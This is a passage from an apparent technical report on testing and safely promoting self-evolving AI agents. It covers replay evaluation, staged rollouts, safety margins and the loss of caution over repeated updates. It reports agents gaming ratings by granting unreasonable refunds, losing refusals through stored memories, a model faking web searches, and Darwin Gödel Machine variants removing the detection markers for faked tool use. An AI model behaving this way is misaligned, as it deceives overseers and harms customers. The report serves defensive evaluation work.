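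A single run of each version would be weak evidence, because a set of 40 cases may be unusually easy or hard. The experimenters would need about 40 runs of each version, each with a different random gate set, to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* tracked a similar gap throughout its search, but its agents could see the score they were raising. Developers still have no measurements of how quickly hidden sets become less reliable with reuse, so they have no data on which to base a replacement schedule.

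## Whether replays of past cases predict live behaviour

Even a gate set that stays hidden and never wears out can mislead, because its cases come from the past. A developer who wants to know how a candidate will treat next week's customers usually has only records of how the incumbent treated last month's. Developers use the word "replay" for three different ways of using such records:

- **Rerunning recorded inputs.** The program gives the candidate the messages that past customers sent and grades its new answers.
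- **Exact replay.** The program reproduces a recorded run from its log, using stored model and tool responses and making no new model calls.
- **Off-policy estimation.** An analyst uses the log of one policy to calculate how well a different policy would have done, without running it on anyone.

Exact replay is mainly useful for audits. *Regimes* (Nakajima, 2026) describes an evolution loop that logs every diagnosis, edit and gate decision, so an auditor can later reproduce a promotion and see the evidence for it. But exact replay cannot forecast a new candidate's behaviour, because the log was recorded before that candidate existed. It also gives the same result every time, which hides how much the agent's score varies. Nakajima notes that measuring this variation requires new model calls, and uses differences between runs to estimate it at two to four points.

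### Estimating a new policy from an old log

Off-policy estimation works best for single decisions, such as which news article to show. Li, Chu and colleagues (2010), in *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms*, tested it on the front page of Yahoo. Some visitors saw an article picked at random from a pool of about 20, and the log recorded whether they clicked. To evaluate a new policy, the program works out which article the policy would have shown each of these visitors and keeps only the visits where the visitor actually saw that article. The click rate over those visits is the estimate of the new policy's click rate.

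When each visitor is shown an article chosen at random from K, every visit has a 1/K chance of counting, whoever the visitor was. The visits that count are therefore a fair sample, and Li and colleagues prove that the estimate is unbiased if visits are independent. With 20 articles, the method uses only about two million of 40 million logged events. On each of ten days, the estimated click rate for one policy was very close to its live rate.

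The method's estimates can be badly biased when the content changes quickly. *Improving offline evaluation of contextual bandit algorithms via bootstrapping techniques* (2014) explains that skipping events makes time appear to speed up. A policy that learns as it goes then has only a small part of the short time each article is available to learn from.

Most logs do not come from random choices, but importance weighting can correct for this if the log records how likely each choice was. Suppose the incumbent offers a voucher in 20% of complaints and the candidate would offer one in 60%. Each logged voucher then counts three times. For a run of T steps, the weights multiply:

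w = (c₁/b₁) × (c₂/b₂) × … × (c_T/b_T)

where c and b are the probabilities that the candidate and the incumbent, respectively, would take the logged action at each step.

Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, used these weights to decide whether to promote a candidate. Their method chooses one candidate using a fifth of the recorded runs, then uses the rest to calculate a lower bound on its performance. It promotes the candidate only if this bound reaches a baseline, such as the incumbent's estimated performance.

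In a standard control problem, the most cautious version of the method found an improvement with 900 recorded runs. It wrongly approved a policy in fewer than 0.6% of cases, below the 5% allowed. The experiments measured the new policies in simulations, one of which used a company's advertising data, so they do not show how well the bound would hold in live use. The method also assumes that the future will resemble the past.

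The 5% allowance applies to each promotion, as in PACE. Thomas and colleagues originally wrote that the total risk over any number of rounds was at most twice the allowance. In *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015*, Thomas (2017) corrected this bound to k times the allowance over k rounds. With a 5% allowance, the bound reaches 100% after 20 rounds and no longer limits the risk.

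### Why long agent runs defeat these estimates

A customer-service conversation can involve twenty decisions. If a candidate has a 90% chance of matching the logged decision at each step, independently of the other steps, it matches every decision in about 35% of ten-step conversations and 12% of twenty-step ones. Out of 4,000 recorded twenty-step conversations, about 490 would match throughout.

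Most of the matching conversations are ones in which the new instruction made no difference, so they are not enough to predict its effect. If the instruction makes the agent ask a question that the incumbent never asked, the log contains no reply to it, and weighting the logged conversations cannot supply one.

Even if the log includes random choices, the weights become erratic in long runs. Guo, Thomas and Brunskill (2017), in *Using Options and Covariance Testing for Long Horizon Off-Policy Policy Evaluation*, prove that the squared error can grow as fast as 2 to the power of the number of steps, and mention dialogue systems as an application with this problem. Suppose the incumbent chooses between two actions by tossing a coin at each of 20 steps, while the candidate always takes the first action. Only about one logged run in a million matches the candidate throughout, and that run gets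 a weight of about a million. If the outcome is known only at the end, an estimate from 10,000 runs will almost certainly be zero, however good the candidate is.

One partial remedy, from *Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (2018), compares how often each policy reaches each situation instead of multiplying the weights, but these frequencies are hard to estimate from a log. Another common remedy weights each reward only by the steps that led to it, but *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling* (Liu, Bacon and Brunskill, 2019) shows that this does not always reduce the variance.

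Guo, Thomas and Brunskill's remedy looks better suited to small edits. If a new policy changes only one three-step routine, only those three steps need importance weights. But a language model processes the whole prompt at every step, so a new rule about orders can also change how the agent handles refunds.

### Rerunning recorded conversations

Because of these problems, agent developers usually run the candidate on recorded inputs. The best evidence on how well this predicts live behaviour comes from OpenAI. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) cut past ChatGPT conversations off at a user's message and had a new model write the next reply. A grading model then measured how often the replies showed each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about tool use. After the new model was released, the researchers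 graded its live conversations in the same way.

Across 60 pairs of predicted and live rates from three releases, the correlation was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. The correlation is probably this high partly because some kinds of misbehaviour are always much more common than others. A harder test is to compare the reruns with the assumption that rates will not change. For GPT-5.4, the only release for which the researchers fixed their predictions before looking at the live results, the reruns predicted better than this assumption in 11 of 20 categories but no better on average. They predicted better in eight of the 11 categories where the live rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

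In evolution loops, the assumption that behaviour will not change may be even harder for replays to beat, because a small prompt edit usually changes an agent less than a new model does.

The largest error for GPT-5.4 was in predicting how often it would use the browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The reruns predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the live rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the test and live environments. With a perfect copy of the live environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

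They found this by rerunning GPT-5.4 on its own live conversations and comparing the results with its live rates. Any developer can make the same check before testing a candidate. If the incumbent behaves differently in the rerun than it did live, the test setup needs fixing.

Reruns of recorded conversations are also harder for a model to recognize as tests than traditional evaluations are, which matters because a model that detects a test may behave differently. A detector classified at least 98.9% of traditional evaluation runs as tests, compared with 5.4% of live conversations and a similar share of reruns.

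### Simulated tools and customers

Each of OpenAI's ChatGPT reruns covered a single reply. To test an agent on a whole task, the developer needs tools and customers that respond to what it does.

Williams and colleagues had a language model simulate tool responses in about 120,000 of OpenAI's internal coding sessions. A detector, also a language model, compared a real and a simulated ending to the same session and tried to pick the real one. At first it chose wrongly only 11.6% of the time. The researchers then gave the simulator the original session, a matching copy of the code, a database of past tool responses and read-only network access. This raised the detector's error rate to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. However, the simulator and the detector used the same underlying model, so they may miss the same flaws. A realistic response can also be wrong, which matters if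 an agent relies on it to decide whether an order has arrived.

Simulated customers seem to be less reliable. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compares 31 simulators with 451 real people on τ-bench. The simulators made the tasks easier, which inflated agents' success rates, and gave uniformly positive feedback, whereas real people expressed dissatisfaction. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that an agent's success rate on τ-bench's retail tasks varied by up to nine points depending on which model played the customer. Simulation understated agents' performance on hard tasks and overstated it on moderately difficult ones, so a developer cannot correct for this by subtracting a fixed amount. Simulation was least accurate for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English.

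Testing both versions with the same simulator cancels bias that affects them equally, but not bias that depends on the edit. When the customer-service candidate asks which order a customer means, a cooperative simulated customer answers, while a real one may close the chat. Simulation will therefore tend to favour edits that make the agent ask more questions.

### What three current systems replay

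| System | Cases | What a pass shows | What it does not show |
|---|---|---|---|
| MOSS | The failures that prompted the change | Better handling of those failures | Whether other tasks got worse |
| Regimes | 100 held-out benchmark questions | No lower score on similar questions | How live users will fare |
| CineForge | 15 reserved stories per round | Better results on structural checks | Whether the finished videos are better |

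MOSS, an agent that replaces itself only with its user's consent, tests each candidate version on the failures that prompted the change. The rise from 0.25 to 0.61 that Cai and colleagues reported was therefore measured on the same four tasks the candidate was meant to fix.

In normal use, MOSS grades the incumbent on the original failed transcripts and the candidate on new runs, which favours the candidate. Suppose an agent fails a task at random 40% of the time. The recorded failures all count against the incumbent, but the same agent would pass 60% of new attempts. The published scores are less affected because they average three runs of each task for both versions.

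More seriously, replaying only failures can't reveal damage to tasks that used to work. Suppose an agent handles 1,000 conversations a week and 900 go well. A new prompt fixes 40 of the 100 failures but breaks 45 of the 900 successes. Failures rise from 100 to 105 a week, but a replay of the original failures shows only the 40 repairs.

OpenAI's study gives some evidence that this matters in practice. The company's older tests use prompts from past conversations in which a model misbehaved. When the live rate of a type of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, these tests predicted the direction of the change 54% of the time, little better than chance. For the same types, reruns of ordinary conversations predicted the direction 92% of the time. The comparison covers at most 27 changes, but the difference is large.

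A developer can replay every recent failure along with a random sample of successes, and weight each case by the number of conversations it represents. In the example, replaying 100 of the 900 successes would show about five new failures. Each would represent nine conversations, so the estimated total would be about 45 new failures.

Nakajima's Regimes loop edits an agent that answers questions about long chat histories, and it tests those edits on cases the agent already handles. Each candidate edit must pass a static check of its code, a trial run in a sandbox, a test on the 50 questions used to diagnose failures, and a test on 100 held-out questions. Over five runs, a model wrote 44 candidates. The static check rejected one, the 50-question test rejected 27, and the held-out test rejected two. The loop promoted the remaining 14.

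The held-out score rose by five to ten points in four of the five runs. In the fifth, six promotions raised it by only one point. The final version in that run fixed seven answers and broke six, whereas the other four runs broke one or two each. The gate accepted ties, so it let through changes too small to distinguish from noise. Nakajima recommends a higher threshold and a rule for stopping once progress levels off.

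*CineForge* (2026) evolves the rules of an agent that turns stories into videos. It reserves three sets of 15 scripts for the gate and reveals each set only after that round's candidates are final. The program replays both versions of the rules from a fixed point in the production process and checks, for example, that every story event appears in a shot. Candidates that affect a model's output must also pass a comparison of newly generated results.

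The gate also requires a margin for error, so with one candidate and a 5% error allowance, the average structural gain over 15 stories would have to be at least 63% of the largest possible gain. Candidates passed in all three rounds, so either the structural gains were very large or the allowance was above 5%.

*CineForge* states that passing the replay does not imply a better video, so it also scores finished videos from 45 other scripts, using a model-based measure that agreed fairly well with experts (a rank correlation of 0.71). The average score rose after each of the three updates, from 4.02 to 4.38 out of 5. This is useful evidence that the gate selected real improvements, although the measure does not record how audiences responded.

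### A prompt change that passed its tests

On 16 April 2026, Anthropic released a one-line prompt change with a problem that its tests had missed. To make its coding agent, Claude Code, less wordy, the company added an instruction to limit text between tool calls to 25 words and final responses to 100 words unless the task required more. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, several weeks of internal testing had shown no regressions.

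Users were already complaining about the agent's quality, partly because of two earlier changes. During the investigation, Anthropic removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for two models, and the company withdrew the instruction on 20 April. A person probably wrote this line, but an evolution loop that rewards brevity could easily produce it. The case supports broader offline tests as well as live monitoring, because offline tests eventually revealed the fault.

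One of the earlier changes would have been harder to catch by replay. On 26 March, Anthropic released an update meant to clear the agent's old reasoning once when a user returned after more than an hour. A bug caused the software to clear it again on every later turn, which made the agent forgetful and repetitive. The change had passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of tests and internal use. A replay that sends recorded messages without the original pauses would never trigger this bug.

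In the other change, on 4 March, Anthropic lowered the agent's default reasoning effort because its tests showed much faster responses with only a slight loss of intelligence. Users said they preferred the more capable setting, and the company restored it on 7 April. Replays could not have shown whether users would accept this trade-off, because recordings made under the old setting do not show how users would feel about the new one.

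### Introducing a candidate to live traffic

The safest live test is to send each new message to both the candidate and the incumbent but show the customer only the incumbent's reply. This keeps the test cases current and reveals faults in the live software. However, the customer responds only to the incumbent, so the test shows little about how a conversation with the candidate would develop. The developer must also prevent the hidden candidate from issuing refunds or changing records.

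A staged release goes further by having the candidate serve a small share of real customers. AWS's *AGENTREL05-BP02 Facilitate reliable adaptation through evaluation-driven improvement cycles* recommends testing prompt changes offline and then releasing them gradually. It warns against letting agents modify themselves while in use, because a bad automatic update can affect every running copy. After its April problems, Anthropic promised gradual releases and waiting periods for any change that might make the agent less capable.

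Small releases take time to produce useful evidence. Suppose the incumbent resolves 65% of complaints and the candidate 70%. A standard test needs about 1,400 conversations with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If a company has 10,000 conversations a day and gives the candidate 1% of them, the candidate takes two weeks to reach that number. A harm that occurs once in 1,000 conversations has a 95% chance of appearing at least once only after 3,000 conversations, or a month.

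Before release, the developer should choose the conditions for withdrawing a candidate. For a customer-service agent, these might include a rise in transfers to human staff, repeat complaints or refunds above a certain amount. Ratings alone are not enough, since users in OpenAI's small trials liked the flattering version of GPT-4o. Some signals also arrive late. A customer who gets a wrong answer about a refund may not complain until the following week.

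Monitoring software checks these figures repeatedly, so a betting test like PACE's would suit it, with the bets placed on the incumbent instead of the candidate. The software would pair each of the candidate's conversations with a random one that the incumbent handled at the same time. Whenever only one of the two succeeded, it would bet that the success was the incumbent's. It would withdraw the candidate once the wealth from these bets reached 20. If the candidate were no worse than the incumbent, the chance of wrongly withdrawing it would be at most 5%.

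MOSS's automatic rollback is much narrower. After a swap, the program checks the new version every five seconds for up to 90 seconds. It keeps the new version after three successful checks in a row and otherwise restores the old one. The checks show only that the software is running and responding, so a version that gives every customer the wrong refund would pass. Cai and colleagues rejected a staged release because each agent is a single copy tied to one user's data.

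### Harm that a rollback cannot undo

Restoring an old prompt takes minutes, but it doesn't recover money that the agent has paid out, unsend a message or make disclosed information private again. Faults can also persist in the agent's memory after the old version is restored. MOSS keeps conversations, memory and credentials outside the software it replaces, so that users don't lose them. A restored agent therefore still has whatever its faulty replacement wrote there.

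During a staged release, the developer can limit the candidate to actions that are easy to reverse. For example, the software could hold refunds for a day, cap their value at a low amount and store the candidate's memories separately until the trial ends. If an action can't be reversed, such as deleting the only copy of a record, a small release reduces the number of people harmed but not the harm to each person. Such actions need a stricter check before any live use, or a person's approval each time.

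### Matching replay results with live results

Developers could settle how far to trust replay by publishing its predictions alongside live results for the same promotions. Williams and colleagues have done this for new models, but none of the prompt-evolution systems described here has a published comparison of this kind for deployed agents.

For each promotion, the company would record the replay's predicted gain, then randomly assign customers to the old and new versions and measure the live gain with the same grader. It should also release a few harmless candidates that the replay rejected, to learn how many good ones the replay rejects. As in OpenAI's study, the comparison of predicted and live gains should include a simple forecast of no change.

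About 30 promotions would give an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.5 between predicted and live gains. With 1,400 conversations for each of the two versions compared, this would take roughly 84,000 conversations, which a company with 10,000 a day could collect in less than two weeks if it could run the trials at full volume. A weak correlation could be due to noise in the live measurements, since each live gain would have a standard error of about 1.8 points. If the true gains had a standard deviation of only 1.8 points, even a replay that predicted them perfectly would show a correlation of about 0.7 with the measured gains.

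## Whether a candidate can do its task better and still become less safe

Even a replay that predicted live performance perfectly would measure only what its grader scores. A candidate can therefore do its task better than the incumbent, have that improvement confirmed by a sound statistical test, and still be more dangerous, for example because it reveals one customer's address to another.

### How an agent loses its caution

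Rules that require caution often lower the score. Suppose the prompt tells the agent to confirm a customer's identity before discussing an order, and in two of the 40 gate conversations the simulated customer gives up at that point. A candidate without the rule gains two passes and loses none, because none of the 40 customers is an impostor. Wahi's optimizer deleted a compliance agent's tax rules because a labelling fault had made them lower the score too. A rule that doesn't affect the score is also at risk, since a gate that accepts ties will let a proposer drop it while shortening the prompt.

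Agents with a memory can become less cautious without any edit to the prompt. They store notes on past tasks and add the most relevant ones to the context for a new task. If the program saves only successes, the notes will cover how to get something done but not when to stop.

Small losses of caution can also add up over many promotions, although no single candidate looks alarming.

### Experiments with evolved memories and workflows

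Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested several kinds of self-evolving agent for unintended harm. One was a coding agent that writes down strategies from its past attempts. It worked on real software faults for three rounds, with the model's weights fixed, and the researchers then asked it to write harmful code. It refused 99.4% of the requests without the strategies and 54.4% with them. The share it carried out rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. This rise is less than half the fall in refusals, so the agent often neither refused nor did what was asked.

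Another experiment used AFlow, a program that searches for better sequences of model calls. After 20 rounds of optimization on coding exercises, the share of harmful requests refused fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, and the share carried out rose from 54.4% to 83.1%. Nothing in the winning design looked dangerous. It generated three answers and had a model combine them into one, which tended to favour the most detailed answer.

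Choosing among three attempts may explain much of the fall in refusals. If each attempt had a 36.3% chance of being a refusal, independently of the others, all three would be refusals only 4.8% of the time. Attempts at the same request are unlikely to be independent, but choosing any full answer over a refusal will still make refusals rarer.

Shao and colleagues also simulated a customer-service agent for 100 rounds and gave it ten test queries after every tenth round. Its behaviour was stable until round 50 and had collapsed by round 60. Between those rounds, the agent granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and began to treat refunds as a way to get high ratings. This was a single run with very few queries, but the logs make the cause fairly clear.

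To test more models, the researchers wrote 40 histories in which a shortcut had earned good feedback, such as reassuring a patient instead of sending for help. Seven models acted against the interests of the user or the company in an average of 71.8% of cases with these histories in memory, and never without them. Because the researchers wrote the histories themselves, the result shows how easily such memories mislead an agent but not how often they arise.

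Reminders helped only partly. When the researchers told the coding agent to treat its memories as references, not rules, its refusal rate recovered from 54.4% to 66.9%. A safety instruction in AFlow's combining step reduced the share of harmful requests carried out from 83.1% to 77.5%.

The study's evidence of gradual decline comes from weight training, where models that trained themselves on their own coding problems became steadily less safe over 200 steps. The refund agent's memory went wrong suddenly, so the study does not show that prompts or memories also decline gradually.

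### Whether ordinary work is enough to cause it

*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), an October survey of 683 papers, is the largest review of the subject. One study it covers, *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), directly tests whether harmless experience can make an agent less safe. Seven models built up memories from harmless web and household tasks while their weights stayed fixed. The agents then faced harmful tasks on three benchmarks. The share they completed rose in all 21 comparisons, by 1.8 to 14 percentage points. Some of the smaller rises could be noise, but chance is unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

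Longer prompts can impair a model regardless of their content, so the researchers ran a control in which they removed the retrieved experience and lengthened the system instructions by the same amount. The table shows the share of harmful browser tasks completed by agents that updated their memories as they worked.

| Model | Before evolution | With experience | Same length, no experience |
|---|---|---|---|
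| GPT-4o | 37% | 51% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17% | 22% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 64% | 49% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 51% | 41% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65% | 79% | 68% |

The content of the memories therefore caused most of the rise. Retrieving more entries made the agents even less safe, although each entry was harmless by itself.

Zhao and colleagues read the cases in which experience had turned a safe response into an unsafe one. Usually the memories had made the agent more inclined to act. But in 18% to 39% of the household cases, depending on the model, they had mainly corrected the format of its output, so it could finish a harmful task that formatting errors had blocked. The old version had seemed cautious partly because of these errors. Any improvement in general competence could have the same effect, so a developer should expect some rise in harm even from a candidate that is no less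 cautious than the old version.

The researchers also added experience from 50 harmful tasks. When the memory included refusals of those tasks, the rise in harm largely disappeared, but the agent completed fewer harmless tasks because it refused too often.

Skills can carry the same risk. In *Practice Makes Unsafe*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested 21 combinations of an agent and a method for evolving its written skills. Evolution raised success on harmless tasks in 15 combinations and raised harm on malicious tasks in 17, so a developer who ranked the methods by task success would have missed the danger. An attacker wrote nine of the 21 tasks in each sequence, so the rise in harm was not ordinary drift. In a follow-up with two combinations and no malicious tasks in the learning phase, the agents still did harm in 16.0% of later tasks. The cause may be skills learned from ordinary work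 or errors by the model that graded them.

*The Devil Behind Moltbook* (2026) reports a similar result for groups of agents that evolved with no outside correction. The agents became easier to talk into harmful answers whether they trained their weights or only accumulated memories. This happened more slowly in the memory-only agents, but their truthfulness fell more sharply.

Chen and colleagues caution that nobody has established how common drift is without an attacker. The study of harmless experience shows that drift can happen with every model tested. However, the study used two memory systems, neither with a safety gate, and its harmful requests came from benchmarks, so it does not show how often an evolved agent would harm a real customer.

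### Checking a candidate against refusals and failures

One agent that Shao and colleagues tested wrote a tool to remove names and phone numbers from customer data. The agent later used the tool on medical records, but the tool left in ages and postcodes, which can be enough to identify a patient. The tool had worked on customer data, but nobody had checked whether it was fit for medical records.

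Chen and colleagues argue that success in one task justifies keeping a record of that task, but not turning the record into a general rule or skill. Before that happens, they want the gate to check the candidate against negative evidence, which includes correct refusals, failures, corrections and near misses. For the refund agent, the gate would replay conversations in which the agent rightly refused a refund and those in which staff later reversed one, and a rule that refunds earn high ratings would fail this check.

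They propose measuring how much of this evidence a loop uses:

negative-evidence coverage = negative cases kept or consulted / negative cases observed

A high value can still be misleading if the log never contained the relevant evidence. For example, if every customer so far has made a reasonable request, the log contains no correct refusals, and the developer has to write some. Chen and colleagues therefore want reports to separate evidence that the loop discarded from evidence that never existed. They present the whole proposal as a requirement for good governance, "not an established end-to-end defense".

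Some systems already use parts of it. *AECG* (2026) counts successes and failures before a stored procedure can become a skill. With n₊ successes, n₋ failures and a recent success rate r, it takes the distribution

Beta(1 + n₊r, 1 + n₋(2 − r))

and uses its mean minus its standard deviation as a readiness score. Eight successes and no failures give 0.81. Two added failures, with r at 0.8, reduce this to 0.55. However, failures whose cause is unclear do not count, and the score concerns whether a procedure works, which is a different question from whether it is safe.

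*Hierarchical Skill Evolution for Coding Agent* (2026) includes risk in a skill's score. It subtracts 0.20 for strong negative evidence and 0.08 for signs of risk, and increases these penalties if a promoted skill later causes a regression. But because everything goes into one sum, a strong record of success can still outweigh a known risk.

A gate in *FINSKILLOPS* (2026), a system that answers questions about company filings, avoids part of this problem. It tests each new skill on a protected set of high-risk cases and questions the agent previously answered correctly. The tests also include questions outside the skill's scope, and a skill that activates on any of them cannot be promoted, however much it improves accuracy elsewhere.

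Repeated success may be weak evidence that a change should be approved, even with extra checks. In *When Not to Write Memory* (2026), an automatic verification step approved 11 proposed memories for an agent, but human reviewers rejected all 11.

### Why a safety test needs a different question

A statistical gate promotes a candidate only on strong evidence of improvement. Developers sometimes use the same kind of test for safety, checking whether violations have risen significantly. This wrongly places the burden of proof on showing harm, because a small test will rarely find a significant rise even when violations have increased.

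Medical researchers face this problem when a new drug is cheaper or easier to take and they need to show that it is not much less effective. They use a non-inferiority test, which assumes that the new drug is worse by more than a stated margin until the data rule this out. For an agent, let v_C and v_I be the violation rates of the candidate and the incumbent, and let m be the largest rise the developer will accept. The candidate passes only if

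upper confidence limit of (v_C − v_I) < m

Suppose both versions face the same 1,000 risky requests. The candidate commits 12 violations that the incumbent avoided and avoids eight that the incumbent committed. The rise is not significant in an ordinary test, since chance alone would produce a split at least this bad about 25% of the time. But the observed rise is 0.4 percentage points, and its upper limit at 95% confidence is about 1.1 points, so the candidate fails if the margin is one point. Cai and colleagues' two-gate rule uses a similar limit for tasks an agent already handles. Because that limit applies to an average, a developer also needs a separate margin for each serious harm.

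Rare harms take many more cases to detect. If the true violation rate is p, the chance of seeing no violations in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, the highest rate that is still plausible after a test with no violations.

| Cases with no violations | Highest plausible violation rate at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 40 | 7.2% |
| 200 | 1.5% |
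| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Even if a candidate completes 200 test cases without a violation, and those cases resemble ordinary traffic, a company with 10,000 conversations a day could still have about 150 violations a day. Ruling out a violation rate of 0.1% takes about 3,000 cases if none has a violation, and more than 4,700 if one does.

The test cases must also include situations in which the agent could break a rule. If only 1% of 3,000 ordinary conversations contain a refund request that the agent should refuse, only 30 of them test that rule. Even if the agent passes all 30, its failure rate could still be as high as 9.5%, at 95% confidence. Developers therefore have to collect or write risky cases deliberately, and then estimate separately how often such cases occur in live use.

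Strict limits also reject acceptable candidates. A candidate with a true violation rate of 0.05%, half the limit, would complete 3,000 cases without a violation only about 22% of the time.

### Comparing with the original version as well as the last one

A margin does not prevent slow decline if each candidate is compared only with its immediate predecessor. Medical statisticians call this biocreep. If each new drug is slightly worse than the last, the approved treatment may be little better than a placebo after several trials. In an evolution loop, the same decline could happen in a week.

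Each candidate should also be tested against the original version. A margin of one point then limits the total rise in the violation rate to one point, however many versions are promoted. The comparison with the latest version is still necessary because, if the fifth version halved the original violation rate, a sixth could double it again and still match the original.

The developer should rerun the original each time rather than rely on its old scores, since the underlying model, the tools or the grader may have changed. If the company changes its policy, a person can choose a new reference version, but the loop should not be able to.

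Overall rates can hide changes that cancel out. Chen and colleagues propose a measure called boundary drift, which compares the agent's decisions on a fixed set of safety cases with those of its original version. If the agent now accepts ten requests it used to refuse and refuses ten it used to accept, out of 500 cases, its refusal rate is unchanged but 4% of its decisions are different. The measure does not show whether the changes are good, so someone still has to read the 20 cases.

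Agents that write their own memories need these tests on a schedule, because there may be no promotion to trigger a test. The refund agent had no new prompt between rounds 50 and 60 and only stored another experience. A developer could treat every batch of new memories as a candidate or freeze the memory between tests.

### When the safety test becomes a target

A loop can exploit a safety test as it can any other score. Some variants of the Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, removed the markers that a detector used to catch faked tool use. An unsafe candidate can also pass by luck. A candidate that commits violations in 1.5% of cases has a 5% chance of showing none in a 200-case test, so if a loop tries 20 such candidates, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes.

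This is a good reason to keep safety out of the score that the loop optimizes. If the safety test can only reject candidates, a candidate gets no advantage from looking safer than the test requires. The loop can still keep unsafe candidates that pass, so the test cases need the same secrecy as those of any other gate.

The easiest way to pass a test made up of harmful requests is to refuse everything. Developers can prevent this by pairing each harmful request with a similar harmless one. For example, if an agent refuses both a refund claim made one day after the deadline and one made a day before it, the agent has not learned the rule.

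Long-term comparisons only require running every version on the same cases at the same time. A developer can therefore write a new set of cases for each major release and run the original, the incumbent and the candidate on it. This avoids relying on a fixed set, which becomes less informative with repeated use. A small fixed set can still serve as an early warning, with no role in promotion decisions.

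For the worst harms, it is safer to rely on limits that the loop cannot edit than on a test. For example, a refund limit enforced by payment software outside the loop's control applies no matter what an evolved prompt or memory contains.

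## What strict gates cost in lost improvement and computation

Most of the safeguards described so far reject some good candidates. In ZayxShawn's milder experiment, for instance, PACE missed 4 of the 18 points available. The loss can be larger over a long search, because a rejected candidate might have led to better ones.

### Weaker agents that lead to better ones

The best evidence for this comes from the Darwin Gödel Machine, whose loop keeps every new agent that still runs and can still edit code, whatever its score. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, call such agents stepping stones. To choose the next parent, the program gives each archived agent the weight

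w = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(a − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n)

where a is the share of tasks the agent solves and n is the number of working children it already has. An agent that solves 50% of tasks and has four children gets a weight of 0.10. One that solves 30% and has no children gets 0.12, so the weaker agent is slightly more likely to be the next parent.

In the run on SWE-bench, two of the best agent's ancestors, from iterations 4 and 56 of 80, scored lower than their parents. A gate that required every version to beat its parent would have rejected both and ended the line that led to the best agent, whether or not the two agents were actually worse. The drops may have been partly noise, since a score of 40% on 60 tasks has a standard error of about six points.

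The researchers also tried other ways of choosing parents. The starting agent solved 20% of the SWE-bench tasks and 14% of those in Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages.

| Next parent | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Any archived agent, chosen by weight | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Always the newest working agent, with no archive | 23.0% | 14.0% |

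The version with no archive replaced its agent even when the score had fallen, so its results are not evidence against strict gates. The version that always built on the best agent is much closer to a strict gate, and it scored eight to ten points lower than the full system. On Polyglot the gap is only four tasks out of 50, but it is larger than the standard deviation of 2.3 points across three runs of the full system, which averaged 40.7%. The version that built on the best agent seems to have been run only once on each benchmark.

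Zhang and colleagues later repeated the no-archive comparison with five runs of their Hyperagents system. The median score for predicting whether a conference had accepted a paper was 0.71 with an archive and zero without one. For designing robot rewards, the median was 0.37 with an archive and 0.12 without one. Here too, the version without an archive accepted every new agent, so these results mostly show the danger of having no gate.

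*Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an agent's own score predicts how well its descendants will do. After each search, the study compared the score that the search had used to rate each agent with the best score among that agent's descendants. On 60 SWE-bench tasks, the correlation was only 0.285 for the Darwin Gödel Machine and 0.444 for SICA, a similar system that builds on its best agent.

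The Huxley-Gödel Machine rates an agent by the combined pass rate of the agent and all its descendants. Suppose agent A passes 24 of 60 tasks, and its three descendants pass 33, 30 and 33. Its rating is 120/240, or 50%. Agent B passes 30 tasks, but its two descendants pass 24 and 21, so its rating is 75/180, or 42%. The search will tend to build on A, although B itself passes more tasks.

This rating had a correlation of 0.778 with later success when agents with more test results were given more weight, even excluding the branch that contained the best descendant. Without the weighting, the correlation was 0.512, compared with 0.406 and 0.444 for the other two systems. The advantage in the final result was also small, with 34 of 60 tasks solved compared with 32 for the Darwin Gödel Machine and 30 for SICA. A gate can't rate a new candidate this way because the candidate has no descendants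 yet, but a loop can keep it long enough to produce some.

### Keeping the archive apart from deployment

A developer can avoid most of this conflict by using different rules for the archive and for deployment. The Darwin Gödel Machine's archive held many poor agents, but Zhang, Hu and their co-authors deployed none of its agents. The Huxley-Gödel Machine uses the results of an agent's descendants only to guide its search, and chooses its final agent by that agent's own passes and failures.

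A developer can do the same by admitting to the archive almost any candidate that runs and applying the strict test only to a finalist. This also saves computation, because a search with 80 candidates then needs one large test instead of 80. The 5% risk of a false promotion likewise applies once instead of 80 times.

This doesn't work if the agent, like MOSS, learns from failures in live use. An archived version has no users, so it produces no new failures to learn from. The developer can explore such a version only by letting it serve some users while it is still worse than the incumbent.

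The immediate loss from deploying a slightly worse candidate may be acceptable. Suppose the incumbent resolves 65% of complaints and the candidate 63%. If the candidate handles 1% of 10,000 conversations a day, the company resolves about two fewer complaints a day. But the candidate also learns from only 100 conversations a day, so improvements that build on it will come slowly.

A loop with a single live version can also get stuck by accepting only real improvements. Cai and colleagues construct a case in which the first approved update is a real improvement, but the updated agent cannot then produce another change that qualifies. A loop that archives earlier versions could return to one of them and try a different update.

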